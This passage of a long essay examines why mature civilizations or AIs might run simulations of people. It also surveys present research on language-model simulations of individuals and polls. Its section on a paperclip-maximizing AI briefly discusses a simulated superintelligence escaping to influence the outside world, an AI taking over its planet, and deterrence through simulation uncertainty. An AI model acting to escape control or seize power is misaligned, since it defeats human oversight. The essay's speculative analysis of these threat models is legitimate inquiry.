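Godfrey-Smith objects that the idea of someone simulating us for amusement involves "unexplained deception". Research would give the simulators a reason to deceive us. If a simulated Kennedy discovered during the Cuban missile crisis that he was in a simulation, he might become reckless or stop caring about the outcome, and his later decisions would be useless for estimating the danger in 1962. Greene concludes that a discovery with a large effect on history would ruin the data, except in simulations designed to study how people react to finding out. He thinks heavy interference would also ruin the data, for example if the simulators changed people's psychology so that nobody wanted to build simulations of their own.

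Researchers would probably find it easy to keep simulated people from discovering that they are simulated. In his FAQ, Bostrom points out that our brains, without any technology, usually stop us from noticing that we are dreaming, however absurd the dream. If a simulated person did notice an anomaly, researchers would have reason to rerun the scene instead of editing that person's memory, because the editing would interfere slightly with the experiment. Either way, the simulated people would have no sign that they were simulated, as Bostrom's argument requires.

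### How many runs research would justify

The value of each further run falls quickly. If the true chance of war is 13 percent, a hundred runs give a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, ten thousand give 0.7, and a million give 0.07. Going from ten thousand runs to a million takes a hundred times as much computation but reduces the margin by only about 0.6 points, and by then flaws in the model probably matter more than sampling error. Rare outcomes require more runs to measure. If one history in a million ends in a particular catastrophe, researchers need about 100 million runs to see a hundred cases, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 20 percent.

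New questions would require new runs, though researchers with full records of earlier runs could often look for answers there. The number of research simulations would therefore depend on how many questions remained and how much anyone cared about them, and it might be a tiny fraction of what a planetary computer could handle. Even so, simulated people would be the majority if more than one civilization in a thousand matured and was willing to run simulations, and each of these ran a thousand complete histories.

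## Simulating other civilizations to predict rivals

A mature civilization has survived the dangers in its own past but may still have to deal with civilizations it has never met. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give this as a reason for simulating people like us. They argue that we probably live in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, an AI that cares only about some arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, treats paperclips as the standard example of a "random" goal an AI might end up with if its makers tried to give it human values and failed.

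### What an expanding AI would want to know

Imagine that such an AI has taken over its home planet and is spreading from galaxy to galaxy. Miller and Turchin's argument about what it would do next has five steps:

1. The AI expects to meet other superintelligences as it expands.
2. Its plans depend on what they value. Some might fight over every galaxy and others might prefer a deal, so the mixture affects how much the AI should spend on weapons.
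3. What they value depends on the species that built them and on the circumstances in which it did so.
4. There are far fewer kinds of mind that evolution could produce than kinds of possible AI, so it makes sense to start with the species.
5. The AI therefore simulates many histories that lead from evolved life to superintelligence, and counts the kinds of AI that result.

Miller and Turchin conclude that we are in one of these histories by also assuming that humanity is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, that other species often do the same, and that we should expect to be wherever most observers like us are. Someone could reject all three assumptions and still accept the five steps, which concern only what an expanding AI would do.

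The AI wants to know its rivals because this helps it make more paperclips. It doesn't need nostalgia for its makers, sympathy for the people it simulates or curiosity about history. Almost any goal that requires resources would give an AI the same instrumental motive. A commenter on the post therefore objected to the emphasis on paperclip maximizers, arguing that an AI that shared its makers' values would also want to know whom it was going to meet. The motive is important for proposition (2) because civilizations everywhere might lose interest in their ancestors and could still be interested in their neighbours.

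### Why the runs would cover our period and then stop

If a species' last decades before superintelligence largely determine what its AI will value, the simulator should concentrate on those decades. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) suggest a span of about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century to the arrival of self-improving AI, because most of the critical choices fall within it. The simulator could create records and ruins of earlier periods without simulating the periods themselves. Miller and Turchin therefore think that most of human history is probably fake.

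The programmer and investor Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, described a search method that would concentrate the simulated people even more. The simulator runs one history up to superintelligence, goes back a little way, changes something and runs the ending again. Then it goes back further and repeats the process, so it never computes a shared past twice. Suppose it simulates the twentieth century once, makes ten versions of the years from 2000 to 2020, continues each of these in ten ways to 2040, and continues each of those in ten ways to 2050. The 2040s then make up 10,000 of the 12,300 simulated years, or about 81 percent, while the twentieth century makes up 100.

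Tallinn offers this as an explanation of why we find ourselves so close to superintelligence. But if the branching continues to the end, the same reasoning implies that we should be even closer, because most simulated people would live in the final months or days. The method is also a poor way to survey rivals, because all thousand endings in the example involve the same species and the same twentieth century. Another commenter on the 2025 post suspects that much of the variation among AIs comes from differences between species and civilizations, and surveying those differences would require simulations with many separate beginnings.

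Miller and Turchin expect the simulator to end or reset a run once humans have lost control to a superintelligence or made sure they will never build one. Letting the new AI keep running could be dangerous because it might find a way to influence the world outside. Similar AIs elsewhere might regard simulating one of their kind as a hostile act. Stopping would also save computing power because, as Turchin and colleagues point out, a new superintelligence would probably start running simulations of its own.

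Stopping early is a serious disadvantage if the simulator wants to learn about the AI. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that a run that ends before the AI improves itself will miss most of the interesting data. The simulator then has to infer the AI's eventual behaviour from its design and the people who built it. This might work if AIs keep their original goals, which they have reason to do because an AI whose goal changed would stop pursuing the old one. If their goals drift over millions of years, the simulator learns much less. One commenter compared the method to studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms from which humans evolved.

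In a later open letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin ask the simulator to keep the simulation running. They suggest that humans could help it practise diplomacy before it meets real aliens, and could look for weaknesses it had overlooked in its plans. These uses would mainly lengthen simulations already running, so they are a weaker reason to start new ones.

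### Why nobody else is in sight

Six years before the post, Turchin and colleagues gave a more general version of the motive when they described what they call a Fermi simulation. Any civilization that sees no others faces the Fermi paradox. It could simulate how other civilizations arise and develop to estimate how many exist and what happens to them.

Saad proposed similar research as a way for humans to learn about their own prospects. A mature civilization has a special reason not to rely on its own history to estimate how often civilizations survive. Only survivors can make the estimate, so they will all find success in their past, whether one civilization in two survives or one in a billion. Simulations could include the failures, but they would still depend on the simulator's understanding of how life begins and how societies work. Until the simulator met another civilization, it would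 have only one real case to check them against.

How an expanding AI should prepare depends on how often life begins and what usually happens to technological species. If life hardly ever begins, the AI can spread without preparing for anyone. If life is common but most technological species destroy themselves, it will find ruins. If AIs replace most of these species, it should expect to meet other AIs and will want to know what they are like.

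Miller and Turchin also use the motive to explain why we see no aliens. A simulator that wants to learn what AI humans would build on their own has reason to leave out any aliens who might interfere. The absence of visible aliens is weak evidence for Miller and Turchin's view, because unsimulated people at our stage would probably see none either. If civilizations are rare, there are none to see. If expanding AIs are common and travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that could reveal them, so a young civilization that still exists will usually have seen no sign of them.

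### Trading with someone out of reach

Some AIs will be too far apart ever to meet or exchange messages, but they might still have a reason to predict each other, because doing so could let them engage in acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* explains that two agents that cannot communicate may each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose one AI wants diamonds but occupies a region rich in iron, while another wants steel paperclips but occupies a region rich in carbon. If each spends part of its resources on what the other wants, both can get more of what they value than if they had worked only for themselves.

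Neither AI can check what the other does or punish it for cheating, so the arrangement relies on prediction. An AI that planned to take the benefit and give nothing would expect a good enough predictor to foresee this and give nothing either. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because they hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and nothing the diamond-maker does can affect the other region.

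In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a superintelligence wakes up and realizes that another may have woken first, a thousand light-years away, and may already be on its way. It cannot find out in time, so both adopt the policy that whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the other's values where this is not too inconvenient.

An AI can only do favours for distant strangers if it has some idea of what they want. LessWrong describes such an AI as estimating how likely each kind of partner is to exist and dividing its efforts accordingly. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that all the partners should pursue the same weighted combination of everyone's values to gain as much as possible. He thinks humans can get at least weak evidence about those values. A superintelligence could look for better evidence by simulating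 the histories that produce its partners, and Turchin and colleagues list this among the reasons to simulate the origins of AI.

Tallinn went further and proposed simulating the partners themselves. Light is very slow by the standards of a fast-thinking superintelligence, and travelling in search of company wastes energy. The superintelligence could instead create interactive copies of the minds that might exist elsewhere and talk to those. This would mean running full superintelligences, which is dangerous and takes a lot of computation. Miller and Turchin's simulator stops early to avoid both problems.

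Simulation is a clumsy way to predict whether a partner will cooperate. If each AI decides by simulating the other, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. They can avoid this by reasoning about each other in general terms, without modelling every thought. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that distant civilizations might coordinate by modelling one another's choices, but this doesn't require the models to contain conscious people.

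Simulated histories would therefore be more useful for learning what partners want than for predicting whether they would reciprocate. Simulations might be unnecessary even for that if what the partners want takes few resources to make. In his 2014 paper, Bostrom considers building an AI that wants other superintelligences to create a particular small data file, and would give them some influence over its resources in return. They would have to guess which file it wanted, but a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different files instead of simulating the programmers to find out which one they chose.

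### How many histories the AI would need

Suppose that one history in 1,000 produces an AI that attacks everyone it meets, and that the simulator wants to estimate this share to within about 10 percent of its true value. If p is the share and r is the typical relative error it will accept, the number of runs it needs is roughly

n = 1 / (p × r²) = 1 / (0.001 × 0.1²) = 100,000.

These runs would include about 100 aggressive AIs. The typical chance error in a count of 100 is 10, or the required 10 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the error is no larger than that, the simulator would need about 400,000 runs.

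If each run covers 150 years and an average of five billion people, 100,000 runs contain as much life as about 15,000 complete human histories. Bostrom's planetary computer could simulate all those brains in about a quarter of a second, even at his highest estimate of what a brain requires. The effect on the number of simulated people would be large. If a tenth of civilizations mature, and one mature civilization in 1,000 carries out a single survey of this size, there are ten simulated histories of the period for every original one. This assumes that humanlike species are as common in the survey as in reality, which is what a representative sample would give. (Whether an alien AI's simulation of people like us counts as an *ancestor* simulation is a separate matter.)

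But the reason to run more simulations soon weakens. One survey measures every kind of AI at once, and greater precision helps little if an AI will meet only a limited number of rivals. If it expects to meet 1,000, about one will be of the aggressive kind, though by chance there might easily be none or three. Learning that the average was 1.1 rather than 0.9 would hardly change its plans.

In a reply to a reader below their letter, the simulator is described as running trillions upon trillions of simulations. Sampling alone gives little reason to run that many. At 100,000 runs per estimate, the simulator would need separate estimates for ten million kinds of civilization to justify even one trillion runs. It might want some separate estimates, though ten million is a lot, because Miller and Turchin expect it to pay special attention to civilizations that arose early and so had time to claim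 more space.

The simulator could also get the same precision from fewer runs by concentrating on species whose futures are hard to predict. A commenter compares this to testing a poker program. After a few trials of a terrible hand, the tester knows that the program will fold, and can use the remaining trials on hands that might be won or lost. Likewise, an AI could run a few histories of a cautious species that always ends up with the same kind of AI, and many of a species whose future depends on small accidents. A larger share of simulated people would then live through narrow escapes and close elections.

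Deterring rivals could take far more simulations than estimating how many exist. Turchin and colleagues describe a benevolent AI that simulates every potentially dangerous AI so many times that a real one could never be sure it was not in a simulation, and would be afraid to harm anybody. They think this might take trillions of simulations. The number matters because the more copies there are, the less confident the real AI can be that it is real. The plan works only on AIs that would change their behavior because they might be in a simulation.

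### Whether an AI could do without them

Miller and Turchin list several reasons why they might be wrong. One is that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to each other. An AI that makes paperclips and one that makes statues both need matter and energy, and the laws of physics limit what either can build. They might therefore fight or negotiate in much the same way, whatever their origins. A commenter thought that an AI preparing for war with an unknown superintelligence would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory than to simulate its opponent's distant ancestors.

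This objection is strong for war. For trade, an AI also needs to know what the other side wants, which game theory takes as given. But two AIs that meet can ask each other what they want, or demand to inspect each other's programs. Simulated histories are therefore most useful for decisions an AI must make before contact, and for trade between AIs that will never make contact.

The range of goals might also be narrow. Bostrom raises the possibility that when civilizations fail to give their AIs the intended values, nearly all of those AIs end up with much the same unintended ones. He does not claim that this is likely, only that nobody understands the process well enough to rule it out. If so, such an AI could learn about most of its rivals by examining itself. It would need some evidence that it was typical, but a few hundred simulation runs might provide that.

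Another commenter doubted that humans could think of any kind of AI that a superintelligence hadn't already considered. That may well be true, but the survey is meant to show how common each kind is, which a list of possibilities doesn't show. A reader asked how often such an advanced civilization would have anything to learn. The reply was that a simulation takes very few resources compared with the value of knowing about potential enemies and trading partners. The discussion compares running one to the United States sending a long-range bomber to photograph Japan during the Second World War.

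The AI's ability to run detailed simulations with few resources doesn't explain why it would choose them over simpler models. One critic of the post remarks that engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule. The same resources could run many more simplified histories, perhaps with nobody conscious in them. The post acknowledges that the most efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers, or that an AI might estimate the mixture of rivals without simulating anything. Every motive for running ancestor simulations raises the question of how well simplified people can replace conscious ones. Predicting rivals differs from the other motives in that a small group may have most of the influence over what an AI values.

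Turchin and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 people are working to prevent global catastrophes, and suggest that a simulation might represent in detail only the people who could affect the outcome. If each of 100,000 simulations contained 1,000 conscious people, there would be 100 million simulated people, compared with more than eight billion people alive today. Even if every original civilization led to one such set of simulations, simulated people would be a small minority overall. But among the 1,000 people represented, simulated counterparts would outnumber originals by 100,000 to one. Miller and Turchin accept something like this, and treat their own and their readers' unusual interest in superintelligence as support for their argument.

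The last objection is that civilizations may be too far apart to meet. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so if intelligent life is rare enough, an AI could fill all the space available to it without finding anyone. Even a small chance of a meeting would justify a survey that takes a planetary computer less than a second, and an AI that didn't know how rare others were might run one to find out. If it became convinced that it would never meet another AI, its only remaining reason to learn about others would be trade at a distance. Bostrom points out that a paperclip maximizer might value only the paperclips it made itself, in which case nobody beyond its reach could offer it anything.

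## Simulating people for entertainment, art and remembrance

Players, artists and mourners would want the simulated people or their world for their own sake, so they might always want more simulations. Researchers and expanding AIs would have little reason to keep simulating people once they had learned what they wanted to know. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for storytelling and entertainment. He based this on the simulations people already like to make, which he called only a rough guide.

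### What a conscious cast would add

Hanson imagines someone who wants to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The computer would have to simulate everyone else there. Scripted characters would run out of things to say long before the party ended, giving the makers a reason to keep improving them. Hanson thinks some simulated people may eventually be as sophisticated as real ones and might not realize they are simulated.

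Makers could accidentally create conscious characters this way. Ted Snyder's essay on ancestor simulations in science fiction describes a 1988 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which the android Data plays Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck, a room that generates simulated places and people. Data recognizes the story and names the culprit at once, so his friend Geordi has the computer change the program to make a better mystery. The new Professor Moriarty turns out to be conscious, although nobody asked for a conscious character.

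If good acting doesn't require consciousness, a company could offer the same party where only the guest is conscious. Some customers might still pay for conscious characters. A guest who tells a joke may care whether anyone is amused, just as people care whether a friend likes them or is pretending. A non-conscious character can't satisfy that wish once the guest knows it isn't conscious. Other customers would prefer a cast that can't suffer.

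### Who would pay

Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, argues that even a wealthy individual would need an economic reason to simulate a universe, because civilizations try to use their resources productively however much they have. He describes three schemes:

- An organization runs the simulation as an internal project, for example as a museum exhibit.
- A provider sells access to clients for a fee or a subscription, perhaps with a free basic version.
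- A provider runs a platform on which outside developers add content, and charges the users, the developers or both.

A project could grow into a service and then a platform, and the operator could also sell the data it collected.

These schemes show how people who couldn't afford their own simulation might still use one. The claim that everyone would need an economic reason to run one is much less convincing. People spend heavily on model railways without expecting a return. Bostrom's planetary computer could simulate all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second, so a hobbyist with access to one would hardly need the simulation to make money.

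The number of simulated people would depend on whether customers shared simulations or ran private copies. A million visitors could share one simulated city, but giving each visitor a private copy would multiply its inhabitants by a million. In *Are We Living in a Family History Simulation?* (2013), the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon imagines a future in which about $150 buys more computing capacity than all human brains combined, and everyone's friends run private simulations of their families on version 42 of FamilyHistory.com.

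If a billion customers each ran one such simulation, containing the full lives of 500 conscious relatives and neighbours, they would create 500 billion lives, about five times the number of people born so far. If a tenth of civilizations matured and one in a hundred of those had such a product, simulated people would make up only about 0.5 percent of human-type observers. That share would rise to about 83 percent if each customer ran a thousand simulations.

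### Nostalgia and art

Peter Jenkins put "reflective nostalgia" first among the uses of realistic historical simulations in his 2006 message, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* The cultural theorist Svetlana Boym contrasts it with restorative nostalgia, which tries to rebuild the lost home. Learning on Screen's *Rebuilding Lost Memory in Digital Games* quotes a description of reflective nostalgia as dwelling in "longing and loss, the imperfect process of remembrance". The article discusses *Ni Shui Han*, a 2018 online game set in China's Northern Song dynasty, and suggests that playing it is more like being immersed in a nostalgic dream than visiting a park with the same scenery as a tourist.

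That dynasty ended about 900 years ago, so people can evidently feel nostalgia for a period that nobody alive remembers, and an advanced civilization might too. But if Jenkins meant the term as Boym does, an imperfect, dreamlike simulation of the past is enough, and the game provides one without conscious inhabitants. Restorative nostalgia is harder to satisfy, since someone who wants the old town back may also want the people who lived there.

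A simulation built for nostalgia could also be full of conscious people who don't share our situation. In "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror* that Snyder also discusses, people with dementia visit a simulated seaside town as therapy, and the dying can move there permanently. Everyone who enters knows that the town is a simulation. We lack that kind of knowledge about our own world, so the existence of such people would be little evidence about whether we are simulated.

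An artist might create a simulated society as a work of art. Samantha Atkins (2001), in *Re: New website*, a mailing-list message about Bostrom's argument, compared an ancestor simulation to "an overly complex snow-globe sitting on some posthuman desk". She called it pointless and even cruel, and thought proposition (2) the most likely of the three if civilizations survive. Pointlessness may not deter everyone, since people buy snow globes and other objects with no practical use. But a museum needs only one copy of an exhibit, so art would lead to large numbers of simulations only if many artists made them or some made long series of variations.

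Atkins thought it more likely that mature beings, especially early ones, would bring some of the dead into the future and let them design new lives. This needn't involve replaying the past, unless that is how they recover the dead.

### Rebuilding the dead

In a talk called *You Only Live Twice*, Alexey Turchin (2019) proposes resurrecting the dead. He describes death as the loss of information, specifically the pattern of connections in the brain, and resurrection as reconstructing that pattern. The paper of the same name explains how a superintelligent AI might do it.

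Suppose the AI is trying to bring back a baker who died in 1931. It has DNA from her grave, three letters, a photograph and her daughter's memories. The AI simulates her life from the beginning, with her DNA and her childhood surroundings, and steers the simulation so that she writes the same letters. It could instead adjust a general model of a human mind until the model wrote similar letters, but Turchin expects this to produce something like a very advanced chatbot. When the simulated baker dies, the AI records the state of her mind and moves her to a second simulation that resembles the afterlife she expected, where she gradually learns what has happened.

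Her life includes her family and customers, so the AI has to simulate parts of their lives too. Turchin concludes that simulating everybody takes less computation per person than rebuilding people one at a time. It also makes better use of the evidence, because a fact such as a town having a tower bears on the memories of everyone who lived there. He estimates that the whole project would need no more than the resources of one solar system.

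The main difficulty is missing information. Turchin says that uncertainty grows exponentially with distance in time, and much is lost even about well-documented people. Nobody knows, for example, whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father. If 30 independent yes-or-no facts about a person are missing, about a billion versions of that person fit the records. Turchin would fill such gaps at random. For remote periods, the AI would then produce people typical of their tribe and time, but seldom the individuals who lived. Splitting Infinity's *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* similarly concludes that, for the distant past, the best anyone can do is sample many different lives that fit the broad course of history.

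Turchin's partial remedy relies on other universes. Bob remembers that his dead friend John had the surname Smith or Simpson, and uses a quantum coin toss to decide which John to create. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, both outcomes happen, in different branches. Somewhere else, a copy of Bob whose friend had the other surname does the same. Between them they create as much of each John as there was before, though each Bob may end up with the other's friend. The scheme fails if there is only one universe or if too few Bobs take part.

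Turchin also answers the objection that it would be better to create new, happy people instead. He says societies don't replace the sick with healthy newborns, partly because people are attached to those who already exist. A revived baker would want her parents back, and they would want theirs, until everyone who ever lived had been revived. This chain leads to the people whom the AI can't identify, but it shows how one early member of a mature civilization, grieving for one person, could start a project that covers all of history.

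Remembrance alone might create fewer simulated people than expected, because reviving everyone takes only one successful run. If a tenth of civilizations matured and each did this once, simulated people would make up only about 9 percent of human-type observers. Proposition (2) would also remain true, because one run is not a significant number of simulations.

The search for the right history could add far more people than the final run. Splitting Infinity suggests taking an event with a known result, such as a spelling bee, and rerunning it with adjusted minds until the result matches. Suppose the baker's life has 20 evenly spaced records, and each attempt has an even chance of matching the next one. If the AI starts again from her birth after every mismatch, it simulates about 105,000 lifetimes on average. If it saves her state after each match and repeats only the part that failed, it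 needs about two. (It would have to go back further if the mismatch came from something in her childhood.)

Turchin gives another reason for repetition. Hostile AIs might revive people to torture them, so benevolent AIs might make enough copies of each person that nearly all the copies would be in their care. The number they made would depend on how many the hostile AIs made.

### Cheaper ways to feel good

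Bostrom suggests that members of advanced civilizations may consider recreation a very inefficient way to get pleasure, because stimulating the brain's reward centres directly would take far fewer resources. But he also says that many humans would certainly like to run ancestor simulations if they had the resources.

The suggestion assumes that people want nothing from recreation except pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard argument against that view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains to give them any experience they like, such as writing a great novel. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Likewise, a chess player who could get the thrill of victory from an electrode might still want to win the game.

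Nozick's argument is about human beings, whereas Bostrom suggests that mature beings may have outgrown such desires. Nozick's argument also gives only limited support to simulated parties, since a guest who wants contact with reality may find a simulated 1999 as hollow as pleasure from an electrode. Making the simulated characters conscious would help, because at least the guest's conversations with them would be real.

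Direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres is an even weaker substitute for remembrance. A widower who misses his wife wants her back, not the pleasant sensation of having her back. And for such stimulation to make proposition (2) true, practically everyone able to run a simulation would have to prefer it. People who spent all their time on it would run no simulations, but they would not stop the few who preferred games.

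### What worlds made for these purposes would be like

Hanson expects simulations for entertainment to be limited in space and time. The millennium party might last one night and include only the people in the building and a few visible from it. If the guest went for a walk, the computer might erase the other guests and generate people in the street. If the guest got bored, it might end the simulation. Hanson infers that people in such worlds should think it more likely that they will be near celebrities and pivotal events, and that their world will end soon. They might also meet simulators who enjoy playing God and reward or punish them for how they live.

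Hanson's reply, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), quotes a message in which the programmer Hal Finney objected that such speculation depends heavily on what the simulators want. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are quite weak and partly outweighed by others.

Bostrom does accept a version of the point about celebrities. In his 2025 FAQ, he asks what Elon Musk should conclude from being Elon Musk. If simulators find prominent people more interesting, and some of their simulations leave most people out, then prominent people make up a larger share of simulated observers than of unsimulated ones. This would give them an extra reason to think they are simulated, though Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky. Simulations that include everyone once give them no such reason.

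Suppose that 1,000 people in eight billion are famous, but that 1 percent of conscious people in simulations are famous. Fame then multiplies a person's odds of being simulated by 80,000. Obscurity lowers those odds by only about 1 percent, because 99 percent of conscious people in simulations are obscure too. An ordinary life would be strong evidence against being simulated only if the simulators left nearly all the obscure people unconscious.

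A simulation built to revive the dead would include obscure people as well as famous ones, and would probably cover a well-recorded period. Turchin suggests starting with the appearance of writing, or perhaps as late as the beginning of the twentieth century. The AI running it would intervene to keep events in line with the records. It would also skip unbearable suffering, such as that of someone burning to death, and supply only its effects, so anyone who actually felt such pain would have evidence that they were not in such a simulation.

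One objection is that our history doesn't look like entertainment or a managed world. Most days have no plot, the laws of nature seem to hold without exception, and nobody visibly hands out rewards. Katsamakas adds that running a universe for fifteen billion years would be a poor use of time, which might count against our being in a simulation. This point is weak because simulators could start the simulation late and supply evidence of an older universe. They could also run it very fast, at least when no slower-thinking visitor was taking part.

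The lack of plot is better evidence, but mainly against short dramas in which everyone conscious is close to the action. If the drama began this morning, a person's dull past could be a false memory, but the present should still be eventful. The lack of plot is weaker evidence against a complete world that a visitor enters in disguise, since most inhabitants never meet the visitor. It is almost no evidence against a resurrection, which is supposed to reproduce ordinary life.

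Even with short dramas, having an ordinary day may not be enough evidence to conclude that one isn't in a simulated drama. Suppose nine in ten people in these dramas are in the middle of something remarkable, compared with one in a hundred unsimulated people. Someone having an ordinary day should then divide their odds of being in a drama by about ten. If people in dramas outnumbered unsimulated people by a million to one, the odds would still be about 100,000 to one in favor of being in a drama.

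## What today's simulations of people with language models show

People already simulate one another with language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a description of a person, such a model can write what that person might say or do. These are not ancestor simulations. They contain no model of a brain, and whether anything in them could be conscious is a separate question. But they are evidence of what one civilization does when simulating people takes few resources, and of how much detail it includes.

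### A day in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small virtual town called Smallville with 25 characters, or agents, run by the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character. For example, John Lin runs a pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, a music theory student, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The program splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores them as John's first memories.

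The model uses these to write a rough plan for John's day, then breaks it into smaller actions. He gets up at seven, brushes his teeth, showers, eats breakfast and checks the news. Eddy passes through on his way to class, and the model writes a short conversation between them about a piece Eddy is composing. The program adds a record of the conversation to John's memory. When Mei gets up and asks about Eddy, the program finds that record and includes it in the model's instructions, so John can tell her about the composition. By nine he has opened the pharmacy. The program turns a short description of John showering into the movements of a cartoon figure, without simulating the water or how it feels.

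John's memory is a list of dated sentences, and it soon grew too long for the 2023 model to read all at once. Before each decision, the program therefore scored every entry:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency drops by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last used the memory, so after a week without use it is about 43 percent of its starting value. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it is new, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them, and gives the model as many of the top-scoring memories as it can read.

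The program also makes each agent reflect whenever enough important things have happened, which is two or three times a day. It shows the model the agent's latest 100 memories, asks which general questions could be answered from them, and saves the model's conclusions as new memories. When a student called Klaus is asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picks the dormitory neighbour he passes most often if the program leaves out this step. If the program includes it, he picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

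The researchers also gave Isabella, a café owner, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Over two simulated days, the agents spread the invitation, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five agents came to the café on time. Words like "asked" are shorthand, and Park and colleagues compare their agents to Disney characters, which only appear to act for themselves.

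"Generative Agents" tested whether the simulated residents of a town called Smallville behaved believably, and they mostly did. The most common errors were failing to find a relevant memory, embellishing one, and speaking too formally. But the residents were invented, so their behaviour couldn't be compared with that of real counterparts.

### Copies of real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made that comparison possible by simulating 1,052 real American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a language model what a participant had said and told it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, as that person would. They removed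 those questions from the material the model saw. The latest version of the study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Method of prediction | Answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
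| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting a person's answers from their age, race and politics worked hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that result and how consistent people were with their own answers. They didn't help predict behaviour when real money was at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, none of the simulations made from prompts alone predicted people's choices better than the average choice did.

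A harder test gave much worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that each imitate one real person, in this case from the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 new studies on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, they compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The personal detail therefore added 0.014. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones was still only about 0.2. For estimating the group's average answer, they were about as good as a survey of ten people.

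The two studies got different results partly because they asked different questions. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also talk about in a long interview about their lives. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Most of the questions the twins answered were less closely related to what the model had been told about them.

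Language models do better at predicting how an experiment will affect a group. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with about 119,000 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of simulated Americans, showed different versions of a message to different simulated people, and compared the average answers. Its predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, even for studies published after its training ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The model ranked the effects well but consistently overestimated their size.

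Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur, published in 2025, by training a language model directly on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' existing models of the same tasks. But when Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, the twins did worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the older model Centaur was built on, or the unfamiliar format of their questions.

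### Where the copies go wrong

Simulated people are too alike. In 154 of the 164 comparisons, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they imitated. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents in long simulations can also drift towards uniform behaviour. This would be a serious flaw in a study of how often a crisis ends in war, because the wars might depend on a few unusually reckless people, and a simulation that makes everyone more typical would leave them out.

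Groups come out distorted too. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, conclude that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Other systems err in the opposite direction. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a system called THESEUS that pulled every party's supporters towards an even split. (The company sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.)

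THESEUS came within about two percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or more obscure questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because all the agents ran on the same model and shared its errors. Changing the order in which a prompt lists the same facts about respondents can also move a national estimate by ten points or more.

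Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) compared synthetic surveys in 14 races with averages of ordinary polls from the same day. The synthetic surveys missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. That is a respectable result for a method that doesn't interview anyone about the race, but ordinary polls would still be more useful to a campaign.

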